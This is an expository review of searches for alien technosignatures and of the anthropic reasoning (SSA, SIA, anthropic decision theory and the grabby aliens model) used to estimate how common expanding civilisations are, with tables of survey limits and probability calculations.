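Narrowband searches would miss a transmitter that spreads its power over many frequencies, as most modern transmitters on Earth do. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft 2026) searched a radio sky survey for such transmitters around stars within about 330 light years. It found 51 secure matches between a star and a radio source. In 50 of them the source was a known natural emitter, and in the other the source was not at the star.

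| Search | Transmitter it could detect | Largest share of stars that could have one | Number in the Milky Way at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margot, within 20,000 light years | narrowband, always on | 1 in 16,000 | 19 million |
| *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch*, within 8,000 light years | narrowband, at least 5 × 10¹⁶ watts | 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
| Croft, within 330 light years | steady broadband, above 1.1 × 10¹⁰ watts per hertz | 1 in 43,000 | 7 million |

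The last column applies each share to 300 billion stars. Even the tightest limit leaves room for millions of powerful transmitters in our galaxy, and weaker ones could be more common. Croft's typical upper limit on transmitter power for a single star is about a million times Earth's radio leakage. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026), a low-frequency search of the whole sky, could have detected something like an early-warning radar no farther away than the outer solar system.

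Limits are tighter for civilisations that are trying to reach us. Zuckerman argues that they would find Earth with large space telescopes and aim a strong beam at it, which ordinary sky surveys could detect. There are about 200,000 old, single, Sun-like stars within 650 light years, one in 100,000 of those in the galaxy. If all of them proved silent, he would put the number of such civilisations in the galaxy below about 100,000. (At exactly 100,000 there would still be a 37% chance of silence, so a limit with 95% confidence would be nearer 300,000.)

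Nobody has yet shown that all aliens are silent. Astronomers have yet to survey most of the radio band. They have a century of optical spectra that might have recorded a laser aimed at Earth, but no one has worked out what those spectra rule out.

### Surveys of galaxies

A civilisation that uses energy must get rid of waste heat, whether or not it wants to be seen. If it surrounded many of its galaxy's stars with solar collectors, the galaxy would look dimmer in visible light and brighter in infrared. A survey can therefore check hundreds of billions of stars in a galaxy at once, though it can detect only energy use on an enormous scale.

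Dust warmed by young stars or by a central black hole also glows in infrared, so a 2015 survey of 100,000 galaxies could exclude only civilisations using more than 85% of a galaxy's starlight. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) sets a lower threshold by treating all the infrared light from each of 19,617 galaxies as possible waste heat. It concludes that at most one galaxy in 6,200 has a civilisation that turns 21% or more of a typical galaxy's starlight into heat at around room temperature.

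*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) objects that this method can't identify a candidate because it doesn't separate waste heat from dust. The method also assumes the same stellar brightness for every galaxy and excludes galaxies with the infrared colours of a starburst or an active black hole, which might contain a civilisation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this exclusion but report nearly identical limits when they put those galaxies back.

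Curtis and colleagues modelled the stars, dust and black hole in each of 129 galaxies. By adding artificial waste heat to the data, they showed that they could detect a civilisation using 4 to 5% of the starlight in old, inactive galaxies, or about 20% in spirals that are still forming stars. They found none, but because the sample is small, up to 2.6% of galaxies could still have a civilisation using a quarter of the starlight.

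Galaxy-wide radio transmissions are another possible sign of aliens. Lacki (2025) calculates in *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* that populations of transmitters whose combined output is on the scale of a galaxy's starlight occur fewer than once per 10¹⁷ stars, or about once per million large galaxies. With 2 × 10²² stars, the observable universe could still contain up to 200,000 such populations.

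These surveys don't rule out civilisations that use modest amounts of energy. Curtis and colleagues consider an astronomer in a neighbouring galaxy examining the stars around the Sun. Even if every one of those stars had a civilisation like ours, their combined waste heat would be 10¹⁷ times too faint to detect.

### Nobody has settled here

Sandberg and colleagues report that most published estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around ten million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age. A civilisation that arose at almost any time in the galaxy's history and kept expanding should therefore have reached us, even if it later died out at home. This makes the absence of settlers evidence about billions of years of history, while searches for signals can only detect civilisations that are transmitting when we look.

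We can be confident that aliens have not dismantled the planets or built cities on Earth. We know much less about whether there are small, inactive probes in the solar system, as Ivliev acknowledges and *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) confirms. This weakens Zuckerman's other limit, of about 10,000 communicative civilisations in the galaxy. Two million stars that are old and Sun-like have passed within 100 light years of us in the past two billion years, and the limit assumes that we would have found a probe from any civilisation around one of them.

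Sandberg and colleagues applied several versions of the Fermi observation to their estimate of N, the expected number of detectable civilisations now in the galaxy:

| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Mean of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None applied | 52% | 38% | 27 million |
| No civilisation among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 2.5 million |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 78,000 |
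| No galaxy-wide energy use in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 19 million |
| No settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 0.072 |

Checking 1,000 stars and finding nothing cuts the mean to a tenth of its previous value but hardly changes the chance that we are alone, because it rules out only the possibilities with the most civilisations. The galaxy survey also has a limited effect, because the team gives only a 50% chance that galaxy-wide energy use is technically possible. Even a universe full of civilisations would therefore have at least a 50% chance of showing none of it.

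Two of the printed formulas don't fit these results. One gives the chance of no civilisation within distance d as 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where n is the expected number within that distance. That is the chance of at least one, and the chance of none is e⁻ⁿ. The published figures move in the right direction, so the error is probably only in the text. The 57% still looks high, because a sphere of that radius contains only a few thousand stars, and a direct calculation with 3,000 gives about 53%.

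The printed settlement formula has an extra term that keeps the chance of seeing no settlers above two thirds, so their absence could not raise 52% to 99.6%. Using e⁻ⁿ alone, where n is the expected number of civilisations that arose early enough to settle here, gives results close to the published ones.

The updates mainly change the least certain factor, the fraction of habitable planets with life. Its median drops from 0.64 to 3 × 10⁻³⁸ after the settlement update, while the median lifetime of a civilisation stays at about a million years. In this model, seeing no aliens is strong evidence that life is rare but very weak evidence that civilisations die young.

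### If the searches fail systematically

Failures to detect a civilisation matter little if they are independent and there are many chances to succeed. If each observation had a 90% chance of missing a civilisation that was there, 1,000 observations would be about as informative as 100 perfect ones. A failure shared by every observation is more serious, because more observations of the same kind wouldn't help. For example, interstellar settlement may be impossible, or advanced technology may look like nature to us.

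Sandberg and colleagues account for this by taking a weighted average of the old probabilities and the updated ones. The weight on the old ones has to be larger than the initial chance of systematic failure, because seeing no settlers is itself evidence that the settlement argument fails. If the chance of failure started at 10%, it should rise to about 20% after this update. The probability of being alone is then about 90% for the galaxy and 76% for the observable universe. If the chance of failure started at 50%, the probabilities are 67% and 53%.

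### Settlers from other galaxies

Civilisations able to travel between galaxies could have come from much further away. The number of planets they could have come from depends on when planets formed, how long intelligence takes to evolve and how fast probes travel.

Suppose that intelligence typically appears about 4.55 billion years after a planet forms, as it did here, with a spread of about a billion years. Suppose also that probes travel at 80% of the speed of light. For each moment in the past, the planets that count are those within the distance a probe launched then could have covered by now. Multiplying that volume by the density of planets old enough to produce a civilisation at that moment, then adding up over cosmic history, gives about 1.74 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets. If a fraction f of such planets yield an expanding civilisation, the chance that none has arrived is

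(1 − f)^(1.74 × 10¹⁶)

The last column below uses the Center on Long-Term Risk's figure of 10¹⁹ rocky planets around roughly Sun-like stars, which may not exactly match the definition of an Earth-like planet used here.

| Fraction f | Expected number that could have reached us | Chance that none did | Expanding civilisations from the observable universe's planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 174 | about 10⁻⁷⁶ | 100,000 |
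| 10⁻¹⁵ | 17 | 1 in 36 million | 10,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.7 | 18% | 1,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.17 | 84% | 100 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0002 | 99.98% | 0.1 |

The absence of visible aliens practically rules out values of f above about 10⁻¹⁵ but has almost no effect on values below 10⁻²⁰. The 95% upper limit is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, which still allows around 1,700 expanding civilisations to arise in the observable universe. At a tenth of the assumed speed, probes could have reached us from roughly a thousandth of the volume, so the limit would be about a thousand times weaker.

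The calculation also treats Earth as a planet that might already have been settled. But if settlers prevent new species from evolving, no new species evolves on a planet that was settled long ago, and every young species finds its own neighbourhood empty. How much this weakens the evidence depends on how we should reason from our own existence. On some theories, our existence also favours values of f close to the limit.

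### What the limits leave untouched

The intergalactic limit applies only to civilisations that expand. If one technological species in 10,000 does so, then a fraction of up to 1.7 × 10⁻¹² of Earth-like planets could produce a technological species, or about 17 million planets in the observable universe. If none expand, the only remaining limits come from searches of nearby stars, whose results are consistent with millions of transmitting civilisations in our galaxy and any number of silent ones. None of the surveys described here would detect an AI that runs on the light of one star and sends out no signals.

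Others may be invisible to us because they are far away and began expanding recently. If an AI began expanding a billion years ago in a galaxy five billion light years away, neither its probes nor any light from its activity could have reached us yet.

Deliberate concealment explains silence less well when many civilisations are nearby, because nearly all of them have to hide. If we would otherwise expect to see 1,000 and each hides with 99% probability, we should still expect to see ten, and the chance of seeing none is one in 22,000. Kipping and Lewis also doubt that a galaxy-wide agreement to avoid us could hold, because messages travel so slowly between stars. AIs that have no reason to broadcast would stay silent without such an agreement.

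### Why a moderately crowded galaxy is unlikely

Kipping and Lewis argue that those who expect searches to succeed need the abundance of civilisations to fall in a narrow range. They treat stars as seats that civilisations fill when they arise and vacate when they die. Once births and deaths balance, the occupied fraction is

F = r / (1 + r)

where r is the rate at which an empty seat fills divided by the rate at which an occupied one empties. If r is 1,000, 99.9% of seats are full, and if r is a thousandth, 0.1% are. Since r could be almost anything, most of its possible values make F very close to one or very close to zero.

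A nearly full galaxy conflicts with what we see, and with the billions of years in which Earth had no technological species. But a search of 10,000 stars is unlikely to succeed unless F is above about one in 10,000. For the search to succeed, r must therefore fall in a window about four orders of magnitude wide. If r were log-uniform over the 50 orders of magnitude below one, the chance of that would be 8%, and Kipping and Lewis see no reason for the range to stop at 50.

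They consider several reasons we might see no aliens even if other civilisations exist. The galaxy might be filling up now, but settlement should take less than a billion years, so we would have to be living in a brief transition. Expanding civilisations might already fill most of the universe without having reached us. Or every civilisation might stop developing at about our level, which they find contrived.

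Their argument discourages hope of finding a civilisation nearby much more than it lowers estimates of the total number of AIs. The observable universe has about 67 billion times as many stars as the Milky Way, so r can vary by nearly 11 orders of magnitude while we should still expect less than one civilisation in our galaxy but at least one in the observable universe. On the same log-uniform assumption, r has a 22% chance of falling in that range, almost three times its chance of having a value at which a search of 10,000 stars would be likely to succeed.

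## Whether our own existence is evidence that life is common

Two people could agree on every figure so far and still disagree by a factor of billions about how common civilisations are, because they draw different conclusions from the fact that we exist. Carter's selection effect suggests that our existence is very weak evidence, since anyone who asks the question must live on a planet with observers, however rare such planets are. But a universe with more civilisations is more likely to contain one like ours, so some philosophers think our existence should count as evidence that civilisations are common.

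### Three theories and one example

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. A hypothesis gains support if it implies that a larger share of the class has evidence like yours. The size of the class doesn't matter, as long as it has at least one member.

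Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers. This means multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the number of observers who would be in your situation if it were true.

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) sets out anthropic decision theory (ADT), which is about choices instead of beliefs. You don't adjust probabilities for how many copies of you exist, but you choose as if you were deciding for all of them at once.

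Suppose there are 10²² stars in the observable universe and 10⁴⁰ in all of space. Suppose also that civilisations arise once per 10¹⁰, 10²⁰ or 10³⁰ stars, and that we consider these three rates equally likely before looking at any evidence.

Under the first hypothesis, there are 10¹² civilisations in view. Even if only one in 10,000 of them expanded between galaxies at 80% of the speed of light, about 170,000 should have had time to reach us, and the chance that none did is e⁻¹⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰. Under the second hypothesis, there are only 100 civilisations in view. If they all expanded at that speed, there would be an 84% chance that none had reached us, so the absence of arrivals hardly helps us choose between the second and third hypotheses.

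| | One per 10¹⁰ stars | One per 10²⁰ stars | One per 10³⁰ stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected civilisations in view | 10¹² | 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Expected civilisations among 10⁴⁰ stars, ignoring settlement | 10³⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Probability under SSA or ADT | practically 0 | 46% | 54% |
| Probability under SIA | practically 0 | nearly 100% | 1 in 8 billion |

SIA multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis over the third by 10¹⁰, because the second implies 10¹⁰ times as many civilisations like ours. SSA leaves the odds practically unchanged, because both hypotheses make it practically certain that at least one such civilisation exists. ADT gives the same probabilities as SSA here, but a decision we make would be repeated 10¹⁰ times as often under the second hypothesis as under the third.

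The SSA figures don't account for the possibility, raised in the previous section, that every young civilisation finds its own neighbourhood unsettled. If so, someone who uses SSA with young civilisations as the reference class can't count the absence of settlers against the first hypothesis, and has to rely on our date of arrival. With SIA, the absence of settlers still counts fully against that hypothesis, because the number of young civilisations today depends on how much space is still unsettled.

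### How hundreds of orders of magnitude become three

A fuller calculation replaces the three hypotheses with a continuous range for f, the fraction of Earth-like planets that yield an expanding civilisation:

f = f_l × f_i × f_s

f_l and f_i are the fractions for life and intelligence from the Drake equation, and f_s is the fraction of technological species that expand between galaxies. For f_l, we can use the bell curve from Sandberg and colleagues but centre it on one origin of life per 10¹⁰⁰ planets, which makes the starting point very pessimistic. We can let f_i be log-uniform from 0.001 to 1, as they do, and f_s log-uniform from 0.0001 to 1.

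The absence of settlers multiplies the prior probability of each value of f by the chance calculated in the previous section, which is very close to e^(−1.74 × 10¹⁶ × f). SIA also multiplies the probability by f_l × f_i, because doubling either doubles the expected number of civilisations like ours, but not by f_s, which concerns what happens after a civilisation reaches our stage.

The resulting distribution for f has a median of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ and a peak near 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. With 10¹⁹ suitable planets in the observable universe, the median gives about 390 expanding civilisations, ignoring any that others prevent from arising.

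The range narrows because the two adjustments are both very strong and push in opposite directions. The table shows their effect on a prior that gives each order of magnitude the same probability.

| Fraction f | Chance that no settlers have arrived | Relative weight from SIA | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁴ | about 10⁻⁷⁶ | 1,000 | about 10⁻⁷³ |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 36 million | 100 | 0.000003 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 18% | 10 | 1.8 |
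| 10⁻¹⁷ | 84% | 1 | 0.84 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 98% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 99.98% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 100% | 10⁻⁸³ | 10⁻⁸³ |

Multiplying such a prior by both adjustments gives an exponential distribution for f, with 98% of the probability within less than three orders of magnitude. Moving the prior's centre from one origin per 10¹⁰⁰ planets to one per planet changes the median of f only from 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷. The pessimistic prior gives about four times as much probability to an order of magnitude near 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as to one near 10⁻¹⁷, but SIA weights the latter 10⁸³ times as heavily.

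The number of technological species is much less certain than the number of expanding civilisations. SIA favours a small f_s, because many species like ours can then arise without expanding civilisations filling the universe. If f_s can't be below one in 10,000, the median number of technological species in the observable universe is about 1.5 million. If it could be as low as one in 10 billion, the median is about 1.5 trillion. A count of AIs that includes the quiet ones therefore depends heavily on the assumed lower limit for f_s.

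A simulation can estimate how much space Earth's descendants would reach first, given these values of f. It represents the galaxies within 40 billion light years by 100,000 points, lets civilisations arise at random as planets form, and spreads each one at 80% of the speed of light. At the median value of f, probes leaving Earth now would be the first to reach 0.5% of the space open to them. The average over all values of f is 5%, because Earth's share is much larger in the less likely cases where f is low. Without Earth's descendants, other civilisations would eventually take 64% of the space those descendants would have reached first, and the other 36% would stay empty.

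Changing the assumed speed has little effect on these percentages as long as probes can regain speed along the way. At ten times the speed, settlers could have reached us from a thousand times the volume, so the estimate of f would be a thousand times lower, but each civilisation would also spread through a thousand times the volume. The timing of planet formation matters more, with the 64% varying from 49% to 81% under a range of assumptions.

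### What a survey of distant galaxies would show

SIA also predicts how likely we are to see an expanding civilisation from afar. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020), all expanding civilisations travel at the same speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. We can see one if its light has reached us but its settlers have not. Settlers cover only v³ of the volume that light covers in the same time, and with a wide log-uniform prior, SIA gives

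chance that at least one is visible = 1 − v³

expected number visible = 1/v³ − 1

Neither formula depends on the rate at which planets form. Even if the prior covered 10¹²² orders of magnitude, as one of Lacki's does, SIA would still narrow the appearance rate of expanding civilisations to about three orders of magnitude.

| Expansion speed v | Chance that at least one is visible | Expected number visible | Share of space never settled, if a perfect survey finds none |
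|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 999 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 7 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 49% | 0.95 | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 0.37 | 0.8% |

The last column comes from Olson's formula for the effect of a whole-sky survey. If the survey finds nothing, the expected rate at which expanding civilisations appear is multiplied by v³, where v is their expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the rate falls only eightfold. At that speed or above, SIA still implies that civilisations will eventually settle nearly all of space.

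Finding nothing would not be strong evidence against SIA if v is high, since the chance of an empty survey is 51% when v is 80% of the speed of light. An empty survey would be much harder to explain if v is 10% of the speed of light. The formulas also assume that a civilisation changes its galaxies enough for us to notice. Surveys so far have mostly covered nearby galaxies.

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, treat the speed v and the fraction q of civilisations at our stage that go on to expand as unknown too. (q is the same quantity as f_s above.) SIA then changes the probabilities of both:

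P(q) → P(q)/q and P(v) → P(v)/v³

Suppose you think v is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Expansion at 0.1 leaves room for 729 times as many civilisations like ours, so applying SIA would make you 99.9% sure that v is 0.1. Similarly, if you thought q was equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, applying SIA would make you 99% sure that it is 0.1%.

A perfect survey that found nothing would return the estimate of v to its starting value, because if expansion were slow, many civilisations would be visible. The survey would not change the estimate of q. Olson and Ord find that only humanity's own expansion into space would undo the earlier update to q, and by then it would be too late to act on it.

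### Acting alike without believing alike

ADT is easiest to explain with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and flip a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and if she is woken a second time, she doesn't remember the first. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

At a price of £x, Beauty loses x in total if the coin landed heads and gains 2(1 − x) if it landed tails. If she cares about the total and gives each side a probability of one half, she should buy the coupon at any price below 67p. Someone who uses SIA and gives tails a probability of two thirds would do the same. If Beauty instead cares about her average result per waking, she loses x or gains 1 − x, and should pay at most 50p. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) calls the first betting pattern SIA-like and the second SSA-like.

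The same thing happens with civilisations. Suppose civilisations occur either once per 10²⁰ stars or once per 10³⁰, and a policy does one unit of good in each civilisation that adopts it in the first case, and one unit of harm in the second. SIA makes the first case practically certain, so we should adopt the policy. ADT leaves the two cases about equally likely, but with 10⁴⁰ stars, the policy does about 10²⁰ units of good in the first case and 10¹⁰ units of harm in the second. If we want the largest total good, we should again adopt it.

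The two theories agree because both multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of civilisations that make the choice and by the value of the choice to each. SIA counts the number of civilisations as part of the probability, while ADT counts it as part of the stakes. If we care about the average outcome per civilisation, ADT no longer multiplies by the number of civilisations, and the policy becomes roughly a fair bet. ADT then recommends what someone who had never adjusted the probabilities would do.

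This agreement requires value to grow in proportion to the number of civilisations, so it can fail for someone who thinks that the trillionth civilisation adds less than the first. It can also fail because SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, while ADT can include any agent whose choice is linked to ours. Suppose that life either arises on every planet almost identical to Earth and nowhere else, or arises on half of all habitable planets in many forms. SIA favours the first hypothesis by two to one, but a total view combined with ADT could favour the second by a much larger ratio if many of those other species reason as we do.

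### Objections to SIA

The best-known objection to SIA is the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) describes a version with two equally plausible theories, one predicting ten trillion intelligent species and the other ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA considers the first theory a trillion times more likely. If an experiment seems to refute the first theory, she concludes that the experimenters made a mistake, because mistakes are far more common than one in a trillion.

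*Is Many Likelier than Few?* considers this a serious problem and adds that SIA makes it hard to see how evidence could ever confirm or refute theories that involve large numbers of observers. Olum (2002), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, would accept the philosopher's conclusion if the theories were equally likely beforehand. He also suggests avoiding it by giving each theory a prior probability inversely proportional to the size of the universe it proposes, which would cancel the effect of the larger number of observers.

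*The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012) attributes the problem to the philosopher's other beliefs. She has to be certain that the number of possible people is enormous and that every rival theory with many observers is false. If the experiment went against her, she should doubt those assumptions first.

Neal offers the most useful reply here by distinguishing theories that disagree about the size of the universe from theories that disagree about how densely observers occur in it. He finds no clear answer for the first kind, but thinks SIA gives the right answer for the second. The question of how common life is belongs to the second kind, and a penalty for large universes would not affect it.

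Neal tests his view by adding imaginary companions to the observers in a puzzle. For example, suppose every planet had a guardian who existed whether or not life began there. A guardian who saw a civilisation arise on her planet would have strong evidence that civilisations are common, and it would be odd for the people on that planet to disagree with her after she had told them everything she knew. A defender of SSA can answer that the guardian might have seen an empty planet, whereas the people could not have. The example makes SIA more attractive, but it doesn't show that this difference is irrelevant.

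SIA's prediction that few civilisations expand also troubles people because it implies that we probably won't either. If q is the product of several independent chances of getting past some danger, SIA lowers the estimate of each chance. Olson and Ord therefore conclude that SIA raises the probability of human extinction, and they note that Katja Grace reached a similar conclusion earlier with a model of our galaxy.

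They reply that the prediction can be tested. The same reasoning implies that fast spaceflight will be surprisingly difficult, so if probes travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light begin to look practical, we should doubt either SIA or the model. With ADT, the extra pessimism also has little effect on long-term plans. If few civilisations can expand, there can be more civilisations like ours, but each has less chance of affecting distant space, and the two changes roughly cancel.

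SIA faces a deeper problem if space is infinite. Civilisations are then infinitely numerous whether they occur once per 10²⁰ stars or once per 10³⁰, so the ratio between the two populations is undefined. The usual solution is to compare the number of civilisations in a large finite region under each hypothesis. The ratio stays at 10¹⁰ as the region grows, which is enough for comparing densities. But nobody has a fully satisfactory justification for this method, and it doesn't help with the choice between a finite and an infinite universe, where SIA favours the infinite one infinitely strongly.

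Olson considers SIA the weakest part of his own argument. He is suspicious of it because it can turn almost total ignorance into a precise estimate and make the details of cosmology irrelevant.

### Objections to SSA

SSA's answers depend on which observers belong to the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose them. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum shows how much this choice can matter. He supposes that a tenth of present civilisations have filled their galaxies and that each of those civilisations has a billion times our population. All but about one observer in 100 million would then belong to a galaxy-wide civilisation, so if we are typical observers, we should be very surprised to find ourselves on a single planet.

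The problem goes away if we count civilisations instead of individuals, since nine in ten civilisations are small. Olum objects with an analogy to an experiment in which half the groups have ten people and half have 1,000. Someone invited to join should expect to be in a large group, even if the members of each group discuss their observations together.

Our small population is strong evidence that galaxy-wide civilisations are very rare if the reference class is individuals, but no evidence at all if the class is young civilisations. Neal reports Bostrom's defence that choosing a reference class is like choosing a prior, which many people accept as partly a matter of judgement. Neal replies that the choice of reference class shouldn't affect what we believe about aliens because a reference class, unlike a prior, doesn't express beliefs about the world.

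Neal also shows that the difficulty disappears if we combine SSA with SIA. Let C be the number of observers in the class under some hypothesis and D the number with exactly our evidence. SSA multiplies the hypothesis's probability by D/C, and SIA multiplies it by C:

(D/C) × C = D

The class cancels out, provided it is broad enough to include everyone who could have our evidence.

Neal then drops both assumptions. In his approach, you condition on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists. More civilisations make this more likely, so the result usually matches SIA. But in an infinite universe, someone with your exact memories is bound to exist no matter how rare life is, so this fact favours no hypothesis. Neal mostly limits his argument to universes too small to contain duplicates.

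### Counting humanity as a data point

Daniel Whitmire rejects Carter's argument without appealing to SIA. In *Abiogenesis: the Carter argument reconsidered* (2023), he calls it a case of the "old evidence" problem, which arises when we test a theory against something we already know. If a coin has landed heads 20 times in a row, the probability of that record is now 1, whether or not the coin is fair. To test whether the coin is fair, we have to use the probability the record had before the flips, which is about one in a million for a fair coin.

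Whitmire treats life on Earth the same way. Before life began, Earth was just another Earth-like planet, and it was more likely to develop life if life starts easily. In the University of Arkansas' *New Theory Concludes That the Origin of Life on Earth-Like Planets Is Likely*, he makes the same point about his own conception. He had to have been conceived to think about it, but his existence still suggests that his conception was easy. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* compares the issue to the dispute over whether physical constants that suit life are evidence for many universes.

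The coin example leaves out how we came to hear about the coin. Suppose many millions of people each flip a fair coin 20 times, and we interview only those who get 20 heads. Someone will almost certainly qualify, so meeting one of them is no reason to think the coins are biased. Carter argues that Earth may have been selected in this way. If we specify Earth in advance, life on Earth favours each hypothesis in proportion to how often life begins under that hypothesis, which is the same update that SIA gives for a fixed number of planets. Whitmire's argument therefore needs a reason to treat Earth as chosen in advance, and whether to treat it that way is much of the disagreement between SSA and SIA.

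Baak and Snoek, like Whitmire, count humanity as evidence, but more cautiously. If the expected number of communicating civilisations in the observable universe is n, the chance that at least one exists is 1 − e⁻ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% when n is below 0.051, so they rule out lower values at 95% confidence. The equivalent limit for our galaxy is 8 × 10⁻¹³.

They then remove everything below the limit from their reconstruction of the estimate by Sandberg and colleagues. For the observable universe, the share of the parameter space with n above 1 rises from 74% to 97.6%. For the galaxy, the share with n below 1 falls only from 48% to 32%. Replacing the sharp cut-off with Bayes' rule, which weights each value of n by 1 − e⁻ⁿ, raises the figure for the observable universe to about 99%, so the high figure doesn't depend on the cut-off.

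This calculation relies on the exception that Brewer and colleagues found to Carter's argument, which applies to hypotheses that make observers unlikely to exist anywhere. It doesn't require Whitmire's argument, but it does assume that the observable universe is the right region to count. Baak and Snoek reject limits based on one galaxy or cluster because civilisations could have arisen around any available star. But the edge of the observable universe is only the limit of what we can see from here, and observers beyond it would also find that they exist.

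If the whole universe has k times the volume of the observable part, the limit on n falls to 0.051/k. The table shows the results of applying these limits to the same distribution.

| Volume of the whole universe, compared with the observable part | Lower limit on n | Share of the parameter space with n above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.051 | 97.6% |
| 8 times | 0.006 | 96% |
| A million times | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 89% |
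| 10²⁰ times | 5 × 10⁻²² | 78% |
| 10⁷⁸ times | 5 × 10⁻⁸⁰ | 74% |
| Infinite | none | 74% |

A universe eight times as large, roughly the smallest that observations allow, would barely change the result. One with 10¹⁰⁰ stars, the size Totani considers, would contain about 10⁷⁸ times as many stars as we can see, which would remove almost all of the effect of counting humanity. In an infinite universe there is no limit, and our existence can favour common life only through something like SIA, which compares how densely observers occur rather than whether any exist.

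## What our early date suggests about expanding civilisations

Humans appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. That is early if life can use most of the time that stars will last. The average star will last more than five trillion years, according to Grabby Aliens, the website where Hanson and his co-authors present their model. The Sun will last about ten billion years. Hanson's team thinks the best explanation for our early date is that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for species that arrive later. If they are right, our date is evidence that such civilisations exist. Critics reply that the date may only show that small, long-lived stars are bad places for life.

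### Why our date looks early

Under the hard-steps model, a planet's chance of producing a technological species grows as Lⁿ, where L is how long the planet stays habitable and n is the number of hard steps. The smallest stars can last 2,000 times as long as the Sun. With three hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable for that whole time would have 2,000³, or eight billion, times the chance of one that stayed habitable for the Sun's lifetime. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun.

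Hanson and colleagues assume that the share of planets with lifetimes below L grows as the square root of L, up to some longest habitable lifetime L_max. Combining this with the power law gives the share of all technological species that arise on planets lasting ten billion years or less:

share = (10 billion years / L_max)ⁿ⁺¹ᐟ²

| Longest habitable lifetime | One hard step | Three hard steps | Six hard steps |
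|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion years | 35% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 billion years | 3% | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| 1 trillion years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10⁻¹³ |
| 20 trillion years | 1 in 90,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻²² |

The table assumes that the steps remain hard even over the longest lifetimes and that nothing stops late species from arising.

Hanson's team also worked out the dates at which species should appear. For each past date b, they multiply the rate at which suitable stars were forming, ρ(b), by the hard-steps chance at the planet's present age and by the share of planets still habitable at that age. Adding up over all past dates gives the rate of appearance at time t:

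α(t) ∝ ∫ ρ(b) × (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ × (share still habitable at age t − b) db

If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1% of technological species should have appeared by now under nearly all the other assumptions tested. With six hard steps, no more than 10.6% should have appeared by now even if no planet stays habitable for longer than ten billion years. Being in the first tenth is only mildly surprising, so our early date is a serious puzzle only if planets can stay habitable much longer than Earth.

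The puzzle also depends on assuming hard steps. Olson's earlier model, in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), has no hard-steps power law. When that model leaves out expanding civilisations, it puts humanity only slightly before the average date for species like ours. Mills and colleagues, who doubt that any step was hard, say that humans evolved "on time". If intelligence appears soon after conditions allow it, a planet that lasts a trillion years has little advantage over Earth in producing it.

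### How expansion sets a deadline

In Hanson and colleagues' model, expanding civilisations start at random places, spread at the same speed until they meet, and never give up territory. No species can arise independently in space they already hold, so a young species that sees an empty universe must have appeared before the expansion reached it, however long its star will last. If expansion fills space within a few billion years, every such species will find that it arrived early.

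The chance that an expanding civilisation has started in a given region by time t, if no other has taken the region first, is (t/k)ⁿ. The timescale k determines the birth rate. Besides k and the power n, the model has only one parameter, the expansion speed s.

| Parameter | Evidence used to estimate it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power n | Timing of events in Earth's history | 3 to 12, with a middle value of 6 |
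| Birth rate, set by k | Our date, treated as a typical starting date for an expanding civilisation | Known to within about a factor of two |
| Speed s | No alien territory visible in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

The power here applies to regions the size of a galaxy, so it can differ from the number of hard steps on one planet. Estimating the birth rate doesn't require humanity to expand. Hanson's team compares it to judging a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, which works even if you never jump.

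The speed estimate, like Olson's formulas, relies on the fact that fast settlers arrive soon after their light does. On average, when a new expanding civilisation starts, others already hold a third to a half of all space. If they spread slowly, their territories should look much larger than the full Moon in our sky. We see no such territories, so speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the observations poorly.

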